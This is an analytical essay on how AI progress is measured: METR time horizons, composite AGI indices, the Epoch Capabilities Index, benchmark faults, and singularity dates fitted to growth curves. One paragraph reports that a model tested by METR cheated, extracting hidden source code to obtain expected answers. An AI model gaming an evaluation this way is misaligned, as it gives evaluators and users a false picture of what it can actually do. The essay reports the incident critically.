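To measure a system, METR needs some tasks that it passes and others that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact.

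Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. A month after releasing the suite, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a progress report for February.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and gave its horizon only as "at least 16 hours". It also put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Few trackers state an upper limit on what they can measure reliably, and METR did so when a larger number would have attracted more attention. The same page has a dated log of updates, including the March fix that lowered METR's results.

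A month later METR had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being almost six working years. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

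The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Treating cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring whether users would get the work they asked for, but it may underrate the model's ability, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and wrote that the review hadn't changed its conclusions.

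*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next revision, published in November, which uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Extrapolating from a 12-hour horizon in February at the table's three doubling times gives about 25, 37 and 62 hours for September, when the model was released. A 40-hour week is closest to the 37 hours given by the 131-day trend. This is a loose check, since the previous change of tasks changed GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach 167 hours in April 2027.

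### Objections and METR's replies

METR's tasks cover little besides software, and METR acknowledges that its numbers don't apply to other work. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. Horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon for software would correspond to between 7 and 18 minutes for those tasks. A dashboard that shows "12 hours" without naming the field therefore implies a broader result than METR reports.

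Critics also object to the 50% threshold, because a worker who fails half the time is of limited use. METR replies that higher thresholds are harder to measure and show similar trends. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 204 days at the 80% threshold, compared with 207 days at 50%. If the doubling times stay this close, a stricter threshold makes the forecast dates later but doesn't change the growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, a delay of about 15 months if each doubling takes 131 days. METR's reply is weaker for work that needs 98% reliability or more, because METR has no measurements at that level.

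In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. A person who contributed tasks raised similar doubts in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. One of the paper's authors replied there that good tasks are expensive, so the team had made only as many as it needed for acceptable error bars. METR also argues that consistency in timing matters more than the exact level. That is a good defence of the slope over several orders of magnitude, but a poor one of the values since late 2025, which depend on long tasks that almost nobody has timed.

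*The latest AI scaling graph* makes a more basic objection, that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success falls quite regularly as human time rises. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI, using a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved. Human time seems to be a usable guide to difficulty on average, but it is unreliable for any particular kind of task.

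Witkin also complains that METR's tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer has to be able to score them. The November revision partly answers this by adding open-ended tasks that people score. METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system can therefore have a time horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers and still fail at deciding what is worth doing, which is a central part of research.

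*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and concludes that real work lags far behind and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to the two ranges, using the geometric midpoint of each, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This calculation is very rough, but it implies that the horizon doubled every five months and that in October it was almost 20 times shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

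Much of that difference in level could arise because METR and OpenAI are measuring different people's time. METR's contractors start a task with no knowledge of the code, and when Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor forty hours would take an insider between two and eight. If OpenAI estimated how long tasks would take its own researchers, the two horizons may be closer than they look, though familiarity with the code wouldn't explain why OpenAI's figure is growing more slowly.

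## Benchmark scores combined into one index

METR measures one kind of ability in depth. Dashboard makers who want a broader measure usually build a composite index, a single number calculated from several indicators by a stated rule. They choose the benchmarks, convert the scores to a common scale, weight each benchmark and combine the results. Statisticians use a sensitivity analysis to check how much other reasonable choices would change the index, which takes only a few minutes for a small index.

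### Six benchmarks at 100%

*AGI.CLOCK* is a one-page tracker that its anonymous maker labels a "scientific instrument". On 13 June 2026 it showed AI at 100% of the "expert-human baseline" and the status of AGI as "reached". For each of six benchmarks, the maker divides the best AI score by an expert-human score, counts anything above 100% as 100%, and takes a weighted average:

index = sum of [weight × min(1, AI score / expert score)]

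| Benchmark | Subject | Best AI score | Expert threshold | Ratio before the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing bugs in real software | 95% | 92% | 103% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 47.6% | 5% | 952% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 94.6% | 69.3% | 137% |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | 89.6% | 85% | 105% |
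| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 91.6% | 78% | 117% |

The page doesn't list the weights, but they made no difference in June because all six scores were 100%, and so was any weighted average of them. The result depended entirely on the thresholds. A threshold of 5% for FrontierMath may be fair for comparison with a single mathematician, who can't know every branch of the subject, but comparison with a team of specialists would require a higher one. If the FrontierMath threshold had been 100% and the weights equal, the index would have been 91%.

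On ARC-AGI-2, AI only tied with the experts. The maker defines AGI as "surpassing" the threshold on all six benchmarks, so by that definition AI hadn't quite reached AGI, but the page labels the tie "threshold exceeded". The page also doesn't name the systems behind the scores, so the six best scores may belong to several systems, none of which passes every threshold.

The cap keeps one benchmark from dominating the index. Without it, FrontierMath's 952% would lift an equally weighted index to 159% even if AI scored zero on the other five benchmarks. But the cap also hides differences above the threshold, so FrontierMath would count as 100% whether the best score was 5%, 47.6% or perfect. An index with this rule can't show progress from expert level to superintelligence, because expert level is its maximum.

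The maker describes the six benchmarks as covering "orthogonal dimensions of intelligence", meaning unrelated abilities, but two of them test programming and another two largely test knowledge. None tests long-term memory or hearing.

### Replacing one benchmark

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the weights. In a hypothetical index, six benchmarks have equal weights, and each has a threshold of 100%. AI has already reached the threshold on five of them, and the sixth is a version of ARC-AGI.

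The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best system scored about 0.5%. In ARC Prize's September tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organization's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context as it works.

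| Sixth benchmark | Score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (assumed score) | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, best system in March 2026 | 0.5% | 83.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with standard software | 62.7% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | almost 100% |

In March, a dashboard maker could have made AGI look close by keeping ARC-AGI-2 or distant by switching to ARC-AGI-3, while reporting every score correctly. The best protection is for the maker to set a written rule, before seeing the new scores, for adding and removing benchmarks.

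Both GPT-6 Astra scores are genuine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher one, which is arguably closer to what a customer would get from a product built around the model. The lower score is better for an index that compares systems, because ARC Prize's standard software treats every developer's model alike. If an index uses the standard score for some systems and the developer's score for others, part of the progress it shows will come from the change in software.

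### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks and colleagues base the percentage in *A Definition of AGI* on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The percentage covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
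| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The domain scores add up to the published totals. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The totals, however, depend on which domains are included. Leaving out one domain at a time and rescaling the rest to 100 gives GPT-5 between 52% and 63%, depending on whether the omitted domain is one of its best or its worst, and GPT-4 between 21% and 30%. The improvement is therefore much more certain than the remaining distance to AGI.

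The ten domains are weighted equally, but the weights within them can be odd. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as the speed of moving a mouse pointer. Avoiding invented facts is worth 4. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the theory's long history in human testing doesn't validate later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and set the pass mark.

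The graders also have to decide what counts as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from one occasion to the next. Developers can partly make up for this by adding a long record of earlier work to the text the model reads each time. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" that mask the missing ability, partly because they become expensive and fail on work that builds up over weeks. A grader who cared only about results might give the system some points for using them. Since people apply the definition by hand, different graders can reach different totals for the same system.

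This may be one reason the index is out of date. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the 2025 table. A dashboard that shows 57% today as the current distance to AGI is using the score of a model released in August 2025.

A score of 100% also wouldn't show how close a system is to superintelligence. GPT-5 already has the maximum score in mathematics, for example, so further improvement in mathematics couldn't raise its total. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately and don't provide a scale for it.

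### Arithmetic and geometric means

The totals in *A Definition of AGI* are arithmetic means, so a strength in one domain can offset a weakness in another. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, long-term memory storage, would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example to warn that the total can mislead, because such a system would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for every domain alongside the total.

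A geometric mean, which METR uses to average human task times, penalises uneven scores. Scores of 90% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. Since the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, a single score of zero makes the mean zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and recalculates the scores using averages that penalize low scores more. GPT-5 gets 58% with the arithmetic mean, 16% with the geometric mean, and zero with the harmonic mean, the strictest of the three. The 58% is one point higher than the sum of the published domain scores.

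The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid this. With the published domain scores, a replacement value of one in a million gives 15%, 0.1% gives 31%, and 1% gives 39%. The choice of value can more than double the result, even though no grader could tell these levels of memory apart.

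Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 60%, three points above GPT-5's 57%. Its geometric mean would be 54%, compared with 15% for GPT-5 with the smallest replacement for its zero score. A tracker that used geometric means would therefore change little for years and then jump when developers solved one problem, while one that used arithmetic means would rise only slightly.

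To avoid depending on a single formula, Fourati averages the results across a range of means from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He supports the GPT-5 figure by noting that it is close to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% in two configurations. This is weak support, since two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. By June 2026, *AGI.CLOCK* listed a best score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and general intelligence had probably not grown by as much.

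The right mean depends on what the index is for. A system without long-term memory can still be excellent at answering questions, and an arithmetic mean reflects that usefulness reasonably well. But if a definition requires AI to match a person in every domain, the lowest score shows most directly whether a system meets it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*AGI.CLOCK* and *A Definition of AGI* both need someone to set a human standard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does not, because it estimates the ability of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the paper and some Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

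The model predicts a system's score on a benchmark as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The curve has the same S shape as the one METR fits, but the difficulties come from AI scores rather than from how long people take to do the tasks.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates systems. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a system needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI separates systems near its difficulty well but soon saturates, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

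Epoch AI can compare systems that took different benchmarks if other systems took both. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark each have a slope of 0.1, and one system scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, its ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult. If a second system scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one, the third is 20 points more capable than the second, even though they took no benchmark in common.

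Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and benchmark had a score, which is why the overlaps matter. They estimated a single best-fitting set of values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each system.

The scores alone don't determine a scale. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

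The index resembles a temperature scale with two fixed points. Differences between scores can be compared, but ratios can't, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. GPT-5's 15% higher score therefore doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that "Absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves".

ECI scores are too uncertain to rank systems that are a point or two apart, and their decimals are false precision. The leading ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In one edition, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, which spans almost half a year of progress at that pace. Epoch AI later gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, an interval from 149.0 to 159.7, which spans about nine months.

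Although the model gives each system only one ability number, it explains 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But a single number can't represent specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on a benchmark that requires recognising places. A system that is brilliant in one field may therefore have a modest ECI.

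Ho and colleagues also used their scale to test whether progress had accelerated. They found a break in April 2024, after which leading systems improved 1.95 times as fast as before. The test is weak evidence on its own, because it also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. But METR's series suggests a change of similar size in 2024, so the speed-up is probably real.

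### Why the index has no point for superintelligence

The ECI has no maximum, and its scale is set by fixing the scores of two AI models. No score corresponds to an average person, an expert, or something far beyond either, so a tracker that announced superintelligence at an ECI of 200 would be using an arbitrary threshold.

It is hard to place people on the same scale as AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to do so in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), with nine groups that range from average people to committees of experts. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score close to chance on GPQA, while many AI systems do the opposite. A single scale can't rank the puzzles as easier than GPQA's science questions for people and also as harder for AI systems.

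The lab therefore estimated four abilities for each system and each group. It had scores for only 6% of the combinations, so it had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, the calculation produced two different answers that fit the data equally well. In six of ten runs, leading AI systems had probably passed average people on abstract puzzles by summer 2026, but in the other four they were still behind.

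AI had probably passed every human group on scientific knowledge, but the lab attributes this mostly to breadth of recall. In its data, skilled generalists score 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A system can beat them by a wide margin without being able to do research. Beating the strongest group, a committee of experts, would not show how far a system still is from superintelligence.

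The ECI's inclusion rule can also exclude the most capable systems. Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes give little information about ability. A system that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would have no ECI until Epoch AI added harder tests, so the index might at first omit a superintelligence that arrived suddenly.

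### Past values that change

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds systems or scores, so a system's value can change even if nobody has retested it. The changes seem small so far. OpenAI's o1 went from 142.3 in one edition to 142.7 in a later one.

Larger changes are possible because the two reference scores are fixed. If new benchmarks showed that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10% smaller than the earlier data implied, Epoch AI would still print 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and every other gap on the scale would grow by about 11%. The trend would look steeper without any new progress. In a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how Epoch AI would re-base the index as today's benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's rough plan was to keep the two values, though it says it may revisit them. A dashboard that shows an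 ECI value should therefore give the date of its edition, and a trend line should use values from only one edition.

### Saturated, faulty and leaked tests

Combining scores into an index does not correct bad ones. FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set, shows how fast a test can stop being useful. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. That December, Ho and colleagues estimated that the most difficult benchmarks were still well beyond the best systems. They suspected that their difficulty estimates were too high, because almost no system had yet scored well on the newest tests and their model had little data to estimate from. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4.

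Benchmark problems may contain errors. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath in 2026 and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked as a failure, so scores from the old and new versions shouldn't be plotted on the same line. *AGI.CLOCK* lists a FrontierMath score of 47.6% without giving the version or tier.

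SWE-bench Verified has different faults. It consists of 500 bugs from real software projects, and automated tests check whether a system has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that AI systems often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which is known as contamination.

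*AGI.CLOCK* lists a best score of 95% on "SWE-Bench". If this refers to SWE-bench Verified, the system failed only 25 problems and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 with faulty tests. It may have passed those by guessing requirements that the problems didn't state or by remembering the published fixes. The last few points before 100% are therefore poor evidence of programming ability, and they lifted the score over *AGI.CLOCK*'s threshold of 92%.

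Makers can replace saturated benchmarks, but doing so changes their index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped three such benchmarks from its index. One replacement, GDPval-AA, uses an AI model to judge which of two systems produced the better document or spreadsheet, then converts the wins and losses into a chess-style rating. Another subtracts points for false answers and runs from −100 to 100. These tests are closer to office work, but their scores don't naturally fit a scale from 0% to 100%, so the maker has to devise a conversion. Epoch AI leaves chess-style ratings out of the ECI for this reason.

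A hard new test immediately lowers a simple average, as ARC-AGI-3 did in the six-benchmark example. It hardly affects the ECI, because the formula predicts scores near zero on a very difficult benchmark. This makes it harder to skew the ECI to make AGI look near or far, though its makers still choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues write that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. Developers also tend to publish their most flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, but it can't correct for a developer that has trained its model to do well on the tests themselves.

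## Dates from a fitted curve: the 1960 doomsday equation and a 2026 singularity countdown

A composite index such as Epoch AI's measures how far AI has come but gives no date for superintelligence. Some people get a date by fitting a growth curve that rises to infinity at a particular moment, then counting down to that moment. They need no definition of superintelligence or threshold score, because the fitted curve determines the date. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot did this for the human population in 1960, and a blogger did it for AI in 2026.

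### How a curve reaches infinity on a date

As an equation, exponential growth is dN/dt = rN, where r is a constant growth rate and dN/dt is the speed at which the quantity N increases. Growth becomes hyperbolic when the rate itself rises with N. In the simplest case r equals aN, where a is a constant, so that:

dN/dt = aN²

The consequence is easiest to see by following 1/N. Its speed of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −a. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, and a straight line that keeps falling must reach zero on some date T. As 1/N approaches zero, N grows without limit:

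N = 1 / (a(T − t))

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, growing at 1% a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles. It reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years.

Weaker feedback can also produce a date. If the growth rate rose only with the tenth root of the size, the same quantity would reach infinity after 1,000 years. But a rate that rose only with the logarithm of the size would produce a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every exponential but never reaches infinity. The assumed form of the feedback therefore determines whether there is a date at all.

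No physical quantity can become infinite, so the formula must stop working by date T. The equation doesn't show what happens instead.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two co-authors published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* in November 1960. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because individuals compete for food and space. The three argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate on a larger scale, improve its technology and grow faster.

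They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They let the data determine the strength of the feedback, and it came out very close to the simplest case:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and an exponent of exactly 1 would give the simple hyperbola. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, which is good for a curve with three fitted constants covering two thousand years.

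*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960) estimates the date as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years. That value falls in mid-November 2026, but the range runs from May 2021 to May 2032, so the title gives one day out of about 4,000. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that the day is also von Foerster's birthday.

The authors also defended the date by asking what earlier rulers could have calculated from the population data of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the right date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This is a sensible test, because a predicted date is more credible if it settles as data accumulate. Their other defence, that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, was weaker because the 4% is measured in calendar years since Christ. On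 their curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between Christ's birth and 1958, but had to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

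The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except the last, which comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The predicted date has passed, but its error range has not fully passed. Even if T were May 2032, the end of that range, and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would give about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

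For more than thirty years, however, world population was higher than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994. The predicted and actual populations were both near 5.6 billion at the time, so the date when population fell behind depends on which population estimate one uses.

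The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the 1960 forecast unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). But the economist Javier Birchenall points out in an October 2026 essay in *Science*, quoted by Nautilus, that the forecast did better than demographers' own projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

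The doomsday equation assumes that the population growth rate keeps rising. Comparing growth rates would have shown by 1980 that this assumption had failed, more than a decade before the population totals did. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula required only 1.55% that year, so the actual population grew faster than the formula predicted. But the formula required growth to reach 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000, while actual growth slowed to about 1.8% and then 1.3%.

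Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. IBTimes UK lists the reasons as better access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Better technology still brought more food and longer lives but no longer more births, so the growth rate stopped rising with the size of the population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the 1960 equation described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending.

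The population couldn't have followed the curve all the way to T in any case. The Week reports that critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the fitted curve, the doubling time is about half the time left until T, so it would have dropped below nine months in May 2025.

Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, Birchenall urges the same caution about AI, where rapid progress can be real without necessarily accelerating.

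The authors were partly joking. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the result literally and used it to argue for a "peoplo-stat", a control on birth rates that would hold the population steady. The historian MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in his replies to critics. His papers show that in an earlier version humanity would "choke" to death instead of being "squeezed". Many readers missed the joke, and textbooks cited the equation at face value into the 1980s. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry presented it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason to use pesticides.

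### A countdown to a Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 the blogger Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-satirical post with a working countdown. In discussions of AI, "the singularity" usually means a point after which machines improve too fast for people to foresee events. Pedersen uses the word in its mathematical sense, to mean the date when a fitted curve becomes infinite. He gave that date to the millisecond, and it fell on Tuesday 18 July 2034.

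He collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the amount of AI-generated text that a dollar buys
- the intervals between major model releases
- the share of code written by AI
- the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI that researchers posted to the repository arXiv in the previous twelve months

He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a hyperbola to it:

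y = k / (T − t) + c

Each series has its own k and c, but all five share T. For any trial value of T, ordinary linear regression gives the best k and c. A computer can therefore try one T after another and record how well the curves fit.

Pedersen acknowledges that this search has a flaw. The combined fit keeps improving as T moves further into the future, because a hyperbola far from its date of infinity is almost a straight line. If a series covers five years and T lies 100 years after the last data point, the slope of the curve rises by only about 10% over those five years, or 1% if T is 1,000 years away. When noisy data follow a straight line, the latest T allowed will therefore fit best, so a search that stops at 2100 will date the singularity to 2100.

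Pedersen fitted each series separately and looked for a finite T at which the quality of the fit peaks. Of the five series, only the count of papers on emergence has such a peak, so it alone sets the date.

He confirmed this with a leave-one-out test, recalculating the date with each series removed in turn. The date jumped to the edge of the search range when he removed the paper count, but removing any other series did not change it. The AI share of code could not have affected the date because it has only two data points, and a hyperbola with a free k and c passes through any two points exactly.

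On 11 February, Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores after a reader found errors in them. For example, he had listed OpenAI's o1 at 90.8% instead of 91.8%. The new date matched the old one to the millisecond. This confirms that the MMLU scores had no influence on the date, but it doesn't show that the date is robust.

Even the one series that sets the date is weak evidence of hyperbolic growth, because Pedersen's peak test only distinguishes a curve from a straight line, and an exponential curves upwards too. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years and we have five years of data. A hyperbola with the same slope and curvature at the middle of the data reaches infinity about 5.8 years after that midpoint, or a little over three years after the last observation. Repeating the fit a year later with the latest five years of data would give a date one year later. A countdown based on an exponential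 can therefore stay about three years from zero for as long as the exponential growth continues. Pedersen could check for this by running his fit on earlier portions of the data, as von Foerster and his co-authors did with their imagined rulers.

The paper count also rises when AI research as a whole expands, even if emergence isn't attracting a larger share of attention. Pedersen's 95% confidence interval doesn't account for either problem. He calculates the interval by moving T earlier and later until the fit becomes significantly worse, which measures the uncertainty in T only if the series follows a hyperbola.

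He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating. His data fit the claim about excitement but don't establish the one about machines. He took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar series before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't follow a curve to infinity however fast AI improved. METR's time horizons, a better measure of ability, have grown exponentially.

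Pedersen discloses nearly all of this, including that the date describes research papers, not machines. Few trackers that present themselves as serious explain so clearly how little data their headlines are based on. The countdown would still mislead anyone who saw only the timer.

### A hyperbola for METR's time horizons

METR's series is a more natural place to look for hyperbolic growth, since AI systems that write software can help to build their successors. In 2025, soon after METR had added GPT-5 to its chart, a user of the forum LessWrong fitted this curve to the horizons:

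H = A / (T − t)^q

Here H is the time horizon and q controls the shape of the rise. The post reported that hyperbolas fitted much better than an exponential. The fitted hyperbolas put the date when AI systems would be able to complete software tasks of any length at November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday.

With q = 2, the hyperbola's total squared error was 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential. But another user read the code and found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both curves' errors against the horizons.

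The difference matters because the horizons cover a wide range. Suppose a curve misses by 10% on two models, one with a horizon of one minute and the other with a horizon of 100 minutes. The misses are equal in logarithms, but in minutes they are 0.1 and 10, and after squaring, the larger counts 10,000 times as much. A fit to the horizons in minutes will therefore pass close to the last few models and may fit the rest poorly, while a fit to the logarithms gives all models equal weight and may miss the last few by many minutes. The author had used one of these measures to fit the exponential and the other to score it.

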